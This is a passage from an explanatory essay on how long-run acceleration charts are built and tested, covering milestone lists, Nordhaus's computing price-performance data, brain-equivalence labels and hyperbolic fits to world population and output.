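He then gives reasons to doubt all this. He was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the convergence, so he might have picked patterns that placed it within his lifetime. He adds that the historians Kurzweil relied on were all contemporary and presumably had a similar bias. A historian in 1525 might have listed Western printing (about 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge in about 1540.

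His explanation is that individuals and societies may give equal amounts of memory to intervals that get exponentially longer the further back they are. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much memory as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. This could be why, he writes, "there has never been a shortage of prophets predicting that the end is near".

Schmidhuber raises this question but does not test it. Even if he is right about memory, history could still have accelerated. Estimates of population and output, which don't depend on a list of events, show that growth did speed up over millennia. A milestone chart would look much the same with or without that speed-up, so it adds little evidence.

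### Merging, splitting and the last gap

List makers also have to decide what counts as one event. Kurzweil's chart has a single entry for "telephone, electricity, radio". The Technology Liberation Front blogger objects that each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer, and that if they were listed separately, about 15 years apart, the points would no longer fit the line. By that count, major inventions have arrived every 15 to 20 years since the industrial revolution, with no acceleration. Merging old events while keeping recent ones separate makes a chart steeper, and merging recent ones makes it flatter.

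Log-log axes make the effect of choosing different events hard to see. On an axis that covers ten powers of ten, doubling the gap between two events moves its point by only 3% of the axis's length, yet doubling one of the last few gaps can turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

The gap after the newest event on a list is unfinished, and leaving it out biases the chart towards acceleration. Suppose milestones occur at random, once every 50 years on average. A gap that began 30 years ago can appear on the chart only if it lasted less than 30 years, because a longer one would still be open. The finished gaps near the right edge of the chart will therefore tend to be short even though the rate never changed.

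It is better to record the last gap as "at least 25 years", or however long it has lasted. In the invented list from 2000, the line implies that the next event should have come 12.5 years after the one in 1975. The open gap is already twice that long, and it is the only sign on the list that the line is wrong.

### Innovations per head

Dividing by population can reverse a trend altogether. The physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from Bunch and Hellemans's reference book *The History of Science and Technology*. He divided the number of events per year by world population to measure how innovative the average person was. The highest decade is centred on 1845. He then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the yearly figures,

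r = k₁P^k₂ exp(−k₃[P^k₂(t − 1832)]²),

where r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions, t is the year, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ are fitted constants (15.11, 0.3078 and 0.00001732). The curve peaks in 1873. It falls below three, the highest rate of the Dark Ages, in 2024. Huebner treated the total number of events under the curve, past and future, as the economic limit of technology and concluded that the world had reached 85% of it by 2004.

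Huebner notes that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth but that population grew faster. His formula gives about 16 events per billion people per year in 1873, or 22 a year in total for a population of roughly 1.4 billion. For 1995 it gives fewer than 7 per billion but about 38 in total. A chart-maker could therefore use the same list to show that innovation rose by about 70% in total or fell by more than half per person.

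The right denominator depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The rate per head gives some indication of how hard innovation has become for an average person, while the total is closer to measuring how fast technology changes. Huebner calls dividing by population conservative because dividing by world GDP per head, which rose 9.6-fold in the twentieth century while population rose 3.8-fold, would produce a steeper decline. But this also shows how much the decline depends on the denominator.

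Huebner's inference to a limit is weaker still, because it assumes that innovation per head would grow exponentially if no limit were near. Innovation could grow exponentially for ever and still fall per head if population grew faster. By his formula, that is roughly what happened from 1873 to 1995, when events increased by about 0.4% a year and population by about 1.2%. The 85% figure also follows from his choice of a bell curve, which must fall after its peak and has a finite area under it.

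His second measure was the number of US patents issued to US residents per head, which peaked in 1916. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) says this rate had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, replied that newer data put it back at 95% of the peak. However, Smart's review, excerpted in the MetaFilter thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), says he used different Patent Office tables, so the two figures may not cover the same patents. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* adds that patent laws changed a lot over the period, which makes any long patent series hard to interpret.

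Smart also argued that lists miss improvements inside existing products, such as the changes in car technology between the Model T and the Toyota Prius. Huebner thought the list overstated recent innovation because it includes many minor recent improvements, such as 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. These entries are only about 4% of the events his formula gives for those years, so removing them would change little.

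According to Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a repost of a New Scientist article, Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary. Kurzweil's own milestone chart is open to the same objection. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler proposed tracking measured capabilities instead, which avoids deciding what counts as an event.

Modis took a middle position. *A dark age of Innovation?*, a 2005 blog post, reports that he expected a long, slow decline mirroring the earlier climb. His review, *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005), describes the issue as a fall in the share of the world's people who produce innovations, which is a much narrower claim than saying technology is nearing its limit.

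Huebner's count can also be used to check for recency bias. If the editors of the reference book had given equal space to each tenfold step back from its publication in 2004, the book would list about 15 times as many events per year in 1995 as in 1873. Huebner's formula gives a factor of 1.7, and Korotayev's hyperbola implies 4.6. The book's list therefore shows neither the full recency effect nor hyperbolic acceleration since 1873, though a list of thousands of events, most of them minor, need not follow the same pattern as a list of 28 milestones.

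### Tests for a list of events

The most direct test uses lists compiled at earlier dates. A forecaster could take histories of technology published in years such as 1850, 1900 and 1950, extract the major events from each by the same rule, and fit an end date to each list. If recency bias creates the acceleration, later books will give later end dates, and each book will list more events from its own last few decades than later books do for those same decades. If the acceleration is real, the end dates should be roughly the same, and so should the number of events listed for the periods the books share. Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 and the blogger's list of 1906 are both imaginary, so they only illustrate this test.

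Fixing the inclusion rule in advance prevents the list maker from choosing events to fit a curve. If the acceleration disappears under a fixed rule, the choice of events probably created it. If the acceleration remains, the rule still needs to be checked for a bias towards recent events.

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues came close to running this test on US patents. Their algorithm rates a patent as important if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The World Economic Forum's *What's next for the future of American innovation?* (2018) explains that the algorithm needs five years of data before and after each patent, so they rated only patents issued from 1840 to 2010. This excludes the newest patents, whose influence nobody can judge yet. Patents that Patent Office historians consider prominent also tend to get higher ratings. The resulting indices show waves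 of innovation rather than steady acceleration. They cover only inventions patented in the US, and a fire had destroyed early records, including those of the cotton gin and Colt's revolver.

To test how much a chart depends on one person's taste, several raters can choose events separately, without knowing the purpose. If the gaps between events differ widely from list to list, the error bars should include that spread. If the lists agree, personal taste is not the cause of the acceleration, but a bias common to the raters' generation might be. According to the Adam Smith Institute, Woodley (2012) did a check of this kind and found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's innovation rates and figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. Murray's book came out within a year of Bunch and Hellemans's, so the match can't exclude a bias that modern authors share. Comparing raters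 from different periods would be a stronger check.

Dropping the events of the last century removes the ones that are hardest to judge. If the remaining gaps no longer shrink, the acceleration came from the choice of recent events. If they still shrink, recency bias could still be the cause, because it affects the whole list. In the invented list of 2000, each event before 1900 is followed by a gap of half its age, so the dates still converge on 2000.

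In a rough test on Modis's 2026 list, the gaps between events shrink even when those ending after 1903 are left out, but the forecast end date changes. The test assumes that each gap is a fixed fraction of the time left until the end date, and fits this model by least squares on a logarithmic scale. The gaps up to 1903 give an end date of about 1980, with a plausible range from 1950 to 2015. Including the later gaps moves it to about 2040.

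## Assembling a long-run chart of computing performance

Each point on a chart of computing price-performance (computation per unit of inflation-adjusted money) represents a machine with a speed and a price, so the chart doesn't depend on anyone's list of great events. But whoever makes the chart still has to decide how to compare a clerk with a graphics chip, which prices to use, which machines to include, and how to join one technology to the next.

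The economist William Nordhaus made and documented all these choices in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which covers 253 devices in seven stages: manual arithmetic, mechanical calculators, electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. He found that the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

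### A common unit of computation

Nordhaus's unit is manual arithmetic. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 has a computing power of one. Early machines could often only add, so he compared addition times and treated multiplication as repeated addition. For later machines, one of his measures is a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8).

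The formula's numerator measures how much information each operation handles, and its denominator is an average operation time that weights additions seven times as heavily as multiplications. For machines since the 1990s, Nordhaus used SPEC, a suite of test programs that includes chess and weather modeling.

Errors could build up when one measure is linked to the next. To check, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell PC. The PC was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times by the chained index. These figures agree closely, but the test covers only arithmetic. PC price-performance on everyday office tasks grew by 52% a year from 1992 to 2002, compared with 62% on Nordhaus's index. He uses logarithmic rates, on which 69% a year is a doubling. Over ten years, the difference compounds to a factor of almost three.

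The growth rate also depends on the type of operation counted. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several long series, including two that Sandberg and Bostrom derived from the same collection of processor data. In these series, instructions per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and floating-point operations per dollar every 7.7 years, which gives doubling times of 1.7 and 2.3 years.

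AI chips add the problem of numerical precision. They gain speed by working with short numbers, often 8 bits instead of 32, because neural networks tolerate rounding. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's peak rate, so switching a chart from 32-bit to 8-bit operations adds about two doublings through the change of unit alone. The older formulas give higher scores to machines that use longer numbers. Kenneth Knight's formula, which Nordhaus also used, multiplies memory by the word length minus 7, so an 8-bit machine scores one twenty-fifth as high as a 32-bit machine with the same memory and timings. Either treatment is valid, but a chart needs to use one throughout or show both where the series meet.

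### Prices, typical machines and records

Nordhaus's factor of seven trillion comes from deflating by the general price level. Deflating by wages raises it to 73 trillion, because wages rose about ten times as much as prices. Wages are the better deflator for estimating when machines become cheaper than people. But over a century and a half, using them raises the annual growth rate only from 19.1% to 20.6%.

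The result depends on whether the price is for a chip, a whole computer or a calculation. In late 2005, an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell computer containing it cost $809. The official US price index for personal computers, which adjusts for their features, fell by 28.6% a year from 1990 to 2004. Nordhaus's cost of computing power fell by 57.5% a year from 1990 to 2002. The halving time is 2.4 years for the index and 1.2 years for Nordhaus's series, though the two sound like measures of the same trend.

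Chart-makers also have to assume how many hours a year a machine runs. Nordhaus spread its capital cost over 2,000 hours a year. A data-centre chip that runs day and night works 8,760 hours, so changing the assumption where two data series join would cut the capital cost per hour by a factor of 4.4.

The next choice is whether to chart typical machines or record-setting ones. Nordhaus reports the median machine of each period, which can shift because the mix of machines changes. The median memory in his sample halved between the 1970s and the 1980s, presumably because small personal computers had joined it. Median computing power therefore grew by only 8% a year, even though the cost of a calculation fell by 29% a year. Moravec (1998), in *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*, attributes the narrower spread of machines in the 1990s to competition, which eliminated poor performers.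 When the worst machines disappear, a line fitted to all machines steepens even if the best ones improve no faster than before.

A record series avoids these problems, but it can never fall, and stagnation appears only as a stretch with no new points. Records also depend on the measure. The supercomputers that hold speed records do poorly on cost per operation, and Nordhaus calculated that a $50 million IBM model cost about 34 times as much as a Dell PC by that measure.

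The investor Steve Jurvetson, who extends Kurzweil's chart to recent chips, plots only machines that set a record. Their prices and speeds are not always public. For steve.blog's *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (2021), he had to assume the performance of Google's AI chip. When Google later gave him figures, he found that he had slightly overestimated its performance per dollar.

### Joining one technology to the next

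Overlap between technologies helps in checking the join between their data. Nordhaus's vacuum-tube machines run from 1942 to 1961 and his transistor machines from 1956 to 1979, so a chart-maker can compare the two on the same tasks from 1956 to 1961. If the new technology already looks far better at the start of the overlap, the cause may be a change of unit or price.

Dates are another source of error. Jurvetson places Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine near 1900 because he dates its construction to 1890–1910, but the design goes back to 1837. Using the earlier date would add about 60 years of slow growth to the left of the chart.

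Joining general-purpose and specialized computers in one series is riskier. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its special-purpose chips evaluated chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), while its general-purpose part ran at about a thousand MIPS. A chart could show Deep Blue at either speed, and the two are more than 11 doublings apart. AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, pose a similar problem. They belong on a chart of computation for AI, but the rise they produce doesn't apply to all computing.

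The newest point also needs checking. steve.blog's *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) gives a 10¹⁹-fold improvement in computation per dollar, and *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) gives 10²¹. But the top right point on the later chart is a prediction for 2026, so it should not count as evidence that the trend has continued. It shows what an analog chip from Mythic might achieve with a more modern manufacturing process, and Jurvetson had invested in analog chips of this kind.

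### How far the series agree

| Series | Coverage | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 150 machines, 1900–1997 | 2 years in the 1950s–1970s, 18 months in the 1980s, 1 year in the 1990s |
| Kurzweil | 49 machines, twentieth century | 3 years in 1910–1950, 2 years in 1950–1966, 1 year by 2001 |
| Nordhaus | 253 devices, to 2006 | No clear growth before 1945, then 1.5–1.9 years to 1975, 3.2 to 1985, 0.9 to 1995 and 1.1 afterwards |
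| Jurvetson's chart on steve.blog | Record machines, 128 years to 2026 | 1.8 years on average |

The series agree that growth was fast after 1945 and faster by the 1990s, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they share data. Moravec's machines appear in *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, the source list for Kurzweil's chart. AI Impacts found that an earlier version of Nordhaus's study also drew much of its data from Moravec, although the 2007 version adds other sources. The processor data that Sandberg and Bostrom used seem more independent. They also show growth slowing in the 1970s and then speeding up.

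The main disagreement is about the years before 1945. Kurzweil has price-performance doubling every three years from 1910, while Nordhaus finds a rate of improvement that he can't distinguish from zero. Part of the problem is poor early data. Estimates of the same machine's performance can differ by a factor of three, and Nordhaus considered only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940 reasonably well documented. The choice of which years to measure also contributes to the disagreement, as Nordhaus's published figures show.

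### One data set from three starting dates

Nordhaus lists the median cost of computing power for ten periods. He does not list the median dates, but dividing each change in the logarithm of cost by his growth rate for that interval gives them to within about a year. (One cost, for the 1950s, appears as $76.40. His growth rates imply $0.764, so the table below uses that.)

| Approximate date | Cost of a million units of computing power (2006 dollars) | Doublings of price-performance since 1850 |
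|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 458 | 0 |
| 1880 | 146 | 1.6 |
| 1922 | 91.6 | 2.3 |
| 1946 | 25.7 | 4.2 |
| 1955 | 0.764 | 9.2 |
| 1962 | 0.0338 | 13.7 |
| 1975 | 0.000592 | 19.6 |
| 1984 | 0.0000473 | 23.2 |
| 1995 | 0.0000000208 | 34.4 |
| 2003 | 0.000000000137 | 41.6 |

The next table shows least-squares fits of a straight line to the doublings from three starting dates. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth. The table also compares the line with a curve whose growth rate rises steadily.

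| Start | Points | Doubling time | Implied growth, 2003–2025 | Preferred curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 10 | 4.1 years | 41-fold | Two exponentials with a trend break in 1946 |
| 1946 | 7 | 1.6 years | 15,000-fold | Exponential, with weak signs of acceleration |
| 1975 | 4 | 1.2 years | 250,000-fold | Too few points to tell |

A single exponential fits the data from 1850 onward poorly, falling 13 doublings short of the actual value in 2003. A steadily accelerating curve fits much better, and two exponentials that meet in 1946 fit better still, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. For the data from 1946 onward, the accelerating curve again fits better than a single exponential, but an improvement that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. A forecaster could therefore use the same ten numbers to defend acceleration, a single break or steady exponential growth.

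The table also helps explain the disagreement about the early years. Between 1922 and 1955, price-performance doubled every 4.8 years on average, but almost three-quarters of those doublings came after 1946. Kurzweil's window of 1910 to 1950 likewise combines decades of mechanical calculators with the first electronic computers. Averaging over such a window can make a sudden break look like the slow early stage of a steady acceleration.

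### Superexponential growth or two exponentials

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested for acceleration more formally. They used six record series assembled by Koh and Magee, covering data storage, transmission and calculation speed, each with and without cost taken into account. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. The calculation data also come largely from Moravec, according to AI Impacts.

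Nagy and colleagues fitted the curve

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where α and β set the level and pace of growth and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes exponential. At λ = −1 it is a simple hyperbola. For any negative λ, the doubling time falls along a straight line, by 0.69 × |λ| years per year, and growth becomes infinite when it reaches zero. If λ were −0.1, for example, the doubling time would fall from three years to one in about 29 years.

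They also accounted for the tendency of a record well above the trend to be followed by another. Ordinary regression treats the two records as independent evidence and so overstates the certainty of its estimates. Even with this correction, λ was significantly below zero in all six series, which rules out a single exponential. The dates of infinite growth were too uncertain to be useful.

The team then compared this curve with three others: a single exponential, two exponentials joined at a break, and Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil derives the double exponential in the *Singularity is Near Appendix* by assuming that knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed multiplied by the resources devoted to computing, and that those resources grow exponentially.

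On a score that penalizes additional parameters, the two exponentials beat the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series. The double exponential did worse than the hyperbolic curve in four. Nagy and colleagues considered these differences too small to decide between the curves. A test of one exponential against two rejected the single exponential in every series, though standard tests overstate the evidence for a break when the same data are used to choose its date.

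Nordhaus thinks the break is real. The most likely year for it in his data is 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well, and electronic computers appeared at about that time. Nagy and colleagues object that a model that allows one break does not rule out another, so they expect it to forecast poorly. Nordhaus's growth rates support this objection, since growth slowed in the 1970s and jumped after 1985. But these changes are also evidence against smooth acceleration. For the period before 2006, the evidence best supports a large break in the 1940s followed by fast, uneven growth.

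The two readings imply different futures, because only superexponential growth requires doubling times to keep shrinking. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation continued to fall rapidly but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s. AI Impacts found that the cheapest hardware improved at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years between about 2011 and 2017, using theoretical peak speeds at 32-bit precision. Doubling times had therefore lengthened to three to five years, whereas the superexponential curves predicted that they would shorten.

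### Why the joined line outlasts each technology

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, illustrates Kurzweil's succession of S-curves, in which new technologies take over as old ones level off. The median machine in Nordhaus's data ran at 182 million cycles per second in the 1990s and 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. Faster clocks accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in computing power between those periods.

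Clock speeds then levelled off because faster chips produced more heat than makers could remove. If clock speeds had kept growing at the earlier rate, the 2025 successor to the 3 GHz Dell PC of 2005 would have run at about 760 GHz, but desktop processors run at roughly 3 to 6 GHz. A forecaster who used clock speed to measure overall computing performance would have concluded that progress had almost stopped.

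Designers instead made chips do more work in each cycle. They put several processor cores on one chip and used graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many simple operations at once. Neural networks suit this approach because their calculations divide easily into parts. Jurvetson dates Nvidia's lead over Intel on his chart to around 2010, and the newest points are now AI accelerators. The joined line continues through the change but means something different afterwards, because parallel chips do little to speed up a task whose steps must happen one after another.

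Charts that join successive S-curves leave out the technologies that failed, so each transition looks more certain than it was. Jurvetson recommends planning on another 20 years of the same trend. Hindcasts of Moore's law can be used to test such advice, but the current trend also depends on a successor to today's chips arriving in time.

Recent evidence on that is mixed. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a 2026 set of slides by the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy, shows the time between generations of chip manufacturing getting longer. The industry's shared roadmap ended about ten years ago, after 25 years, because it had become too hard to follow. Hennessy also puts growth in demand for AI computation at fourfold a year, about twice the growth rate of GPUs, which implies that GPU performance roughly doubles each year. Price-performance grows more slowly if chips also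 get more expensive: a chip that is twice as fast and costs 50% more offers only a third more computation per dollar.

Estimates of growth in price-performance itself are lower. The post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* acknowledges careful analyses that give a doubling time of two to three years, but argues that Kurzweil's trend since 1900 is a better basis for forecasting. The starting-date example shows the weakness of this argument. A long series gives a more stable average, but much of that average comes from the arrival of electronics in the 1940s, which is a poor guide to the next generation of AI chips. A series of comparable chips at one precision is more useful for forecasting the next few years, though the long chart shows that trends can break in either direction. Limits on spending and power could slow the growth of AI computing before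 price-performance stalls.

### Brain labels

Charts of computing power often mark the levels of insect, mouse and human brains. These labels come from a separate estimate, which the computing data doesn't support or refute.

Moravec started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The human brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He put insects at about 1 MIPS. The same scaling gives about 30,000 MIPS for a mouse brain, if its volume is half a cubic centimetre. The method assumes that the whole brain does as much useful computing per unit of volume as the retina, and that vision programs are about as efficient as the neurons they imitate.

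Other methods give much higher numbers. Kurzweil estimated 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a functional simulation of the human brain. Grace (2015) cites Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second for simulating the brain's individual neurons and their signals. The highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest, or about 13 doublings. Covering that difference would take about 13 years at one doubling a year, but 40 to 64 years at the rate AI Impacts measured for 2011 to 2017.

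An error in the chart's scale has the same effect. AI Impacts noticed that the vertical axis of an early Nordhaus graph differed from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude. Such an error would leave the doubling time unchanged but shift the point at which computers match the brain by about 23 doublings.

The predicted dates for human-level computing power have slipped. Moravec put personal computers at about 100 MIPS in 1997, with power doubling every year. At that rate, they would have reached his estimate of human-level power in about 2017. According to Grace, he wrote in 2009 that home computers had reached 10,000 MIPS and would need another 20 or 30 years to get there. Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, the figure in his own data was two orders of magnitude lower.

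With that shortfall, $1,000 bought about 10¹⁴ operations per second, Moravec's figure for a human brain. The same computer therefore matched a human by one label and was a hundred times too slow by the other, and neither label established what the computer could do.

Labels on a price-performance chart also don't reflect how much people spend. Moravec found that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, even as computing became far cheaper, because researchers moved from $10 million supercomputers to $10,000 workstations. Spending has since risen, and developers now train leading AI systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars. The date when a $1,000 machine matches a brain is therefore a poor guide to when AI matches human abilities.

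## Fitting curves to population and world output

The usual evidence that growth has accelerated over the long run comes from estimates of world population and output. The most famous curve fitted to these estimates reaches infinite population on 13 November 2026.

### The 1960 population equation

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which produces an S-curve. The three argued that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster. They fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

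N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. The curve's root-mean-square error against the population estimates was about 7%, and the stated margin of error on the end date was 5.5 years.

They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they measured these errors against their own fitted date. The errors show that the estimate became more stable as data accumulated, which could happen even if the date was wrong.

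The table below compares the formula with United Nations estimates. The growth rates are annual averages since the previous row.

| Year | Population by formula (billions) | Recorded population (billions) | Growth by formula | Recorded growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
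| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 7.0% | 1.2% |

For over 30 years, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's website lists follow-up articles in *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The slowdown was visible much earlier in growth rates, which had fallen to the formula's level in the 1970s and were well below it in the 1980s, but population took until the mid-1990s to lose the lead it had built up. For early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, compared with an actual population of a little over 8 billion.

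The fit failed because people began having fewer children. Women had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). For most of history, better technology had meant more food and therefore more people. One explanation for the fall in births, from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology also made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

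Nothing in the population series up to 1958 indicated the later slowdown, since growth was still speeding up. The margin of 5.5 years allowed for scatter around the curve, but not for the curve ceasing to hold. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that stopping growth would require cutting the birth rate by about half, which they thought would be extraordinarily difficult to organize. Fertility then fell by half in little more than 60 years.

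In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) fits data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds a much shorter period of hyperbolic growth. He finds that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years, and then gradually accelerated. Growth became hyperbolic only around 1700, following a curve that would reach infinity in 2030, and population has since departed from that curve. Nielsen, by contrast, describes most of the past 12,000 years as hyperbolic, though the two disagree largely about the centuries with the worst data.

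### From population to world output

After birth rates fell, researchers who still expected acceleration had reason to look at economic output, which had not slowed as much. Johansen and Sornette (2001) showed in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that world output from year 0 to 2000 bends upwards even on a logarithmic axis.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for hyperbolic population growth. In his model, each person has some chance of coming up with a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once it exists. A population twice as large therefore improves technology twice as fast. Better technology produces more food, and population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. Population thus rises in step with technology, so its growth rate is proportional to its size, which makes its curve a hyperbola.

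Kremer tested whether population growth speeds up as population rises, using estimates going back a million years. He fitted a growth rate that varies with N^B, where N is population and B is 0 for exponential growth and 1 for a simple hyperbola. For data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. That sample ends just before the relationship broke down, so the good fit is little evidence of whether it would last.

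In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different pattern, describing two million years of world output as a sequence of exponential "modes" (hunting, farming and industry), each growing roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. The growth rate stays constant within a mode and jumps when a faster mode becomes large enough to dominate. If the next jump were of similar size, output would double in about ten weeks instead of the 19 years it took after 2000. Hanson suggested that such a mode might appear within a century. This forecast extrapolates from only two jumps, and we can't tell from the fitted curve what would cause a third.

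Hanson's modes and Kremer's hyperbola can look similar on a chart covering thousands of years, but only the hyperbola implies that growth should already be speeding up. In a sequence of modes, growth can stay steady for a long time before a jump, so the steadiness of recent decades is not evidence that another jump is far away.

### Roodman's stochastic model

David Roodman, then an economist at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions could be random variation around a single accelerating trend. His model is, informally,

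growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shocks,

where Y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback and δ allows for depreciation. A shock has lasting effects because it changes Y, and Y affects later growth. An early invention can bring the whole takeoff forward by centuries, and a plague can delay it.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits the model to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Growth therefore accelerates, though less sharply than in Kremer's estimate. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. As in 1960, the range assumes the model is right.

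Roodman takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse, though he does not believe that output will become infinite. In one simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity depletes, and the explosion turned into a crash.

He also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each observation and checking where that observation fell in the predicted range. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four values since 1990 were low. This pattern is what one would expect if the industrial revolution was a break in the trend and growth then became steadier.

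Without the random shocks, a hyperbola with a B of 0.55 and an end date of 2047 implies growth of 6.5% a year in 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year. From 2019 to 2025, the same hyperbola implies a rise of about 55%, but growth figures from the International Monetary Fund add up to roughly 20%. The pandemic explains part of that gap, but the shortfall began decades earlier.

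Roodman's variations on the data show how much the date can move:

| Data | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with early values lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with early values raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019, yearly values after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
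| 10,000 BCE to 2000, using Brad De Long's output series | 0.52 | 2022 |

The curve fitted to data ending in 2000 reaches infinity in 2031, while the curve fitted to data ending in 2019 reaches it in 2047. Adding 19 years of data therefore moved the predicted date back by 16 years. A forecast that recedes almost as fast as time passes is a poor guide to timing, even if the long-run acceleration is real.

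The choice of series matters even more. The same model fitted to population gives a median date of 2175. When it is fitted to output per person, its median path reaches infinity by 6600 BCE, because the model cannot reproduce a long period of near-stagnation followed by a sudden rise. Roodman thinks total output suits the model best, since a larger economy can invest more in innovation. That argument is reasonable, but a forecaster who uses the 2047 date is relying on it.

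### How much depends on the early data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He objected that the early figures are sparse and partly built from assumptions. He also argued that Kremer's regressions show only that the growth rate has increased, which could also be true if the rate had jumped only once or twice.

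There is good reason for concern about the early population data. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) lists three ways to estimate early populations: genetic evidence, archaeological evidence and educated guesses. McEvedy and Jones, whose population figures Kremer and Roodman both use, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that this is partly because authors copy and adjust one another's numbers. He also found an apparent arithmetic error in a widely cited estimate of 500,000 people for the period before 500,000 BCE. The source's own figures for land area and population density imply 9.65 million.

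Estimating early output requires further assumptions about income. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman multiplies population by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Between the few dates before 1500 that have income estimates, he assumes that income and population rise and fall together. This makes income per person fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe. De Long instead projects the modern relationship between income and population growth back into the distant past. Both methods derive early output largely from population, so the output figures provide little independent evidence of acceleration.

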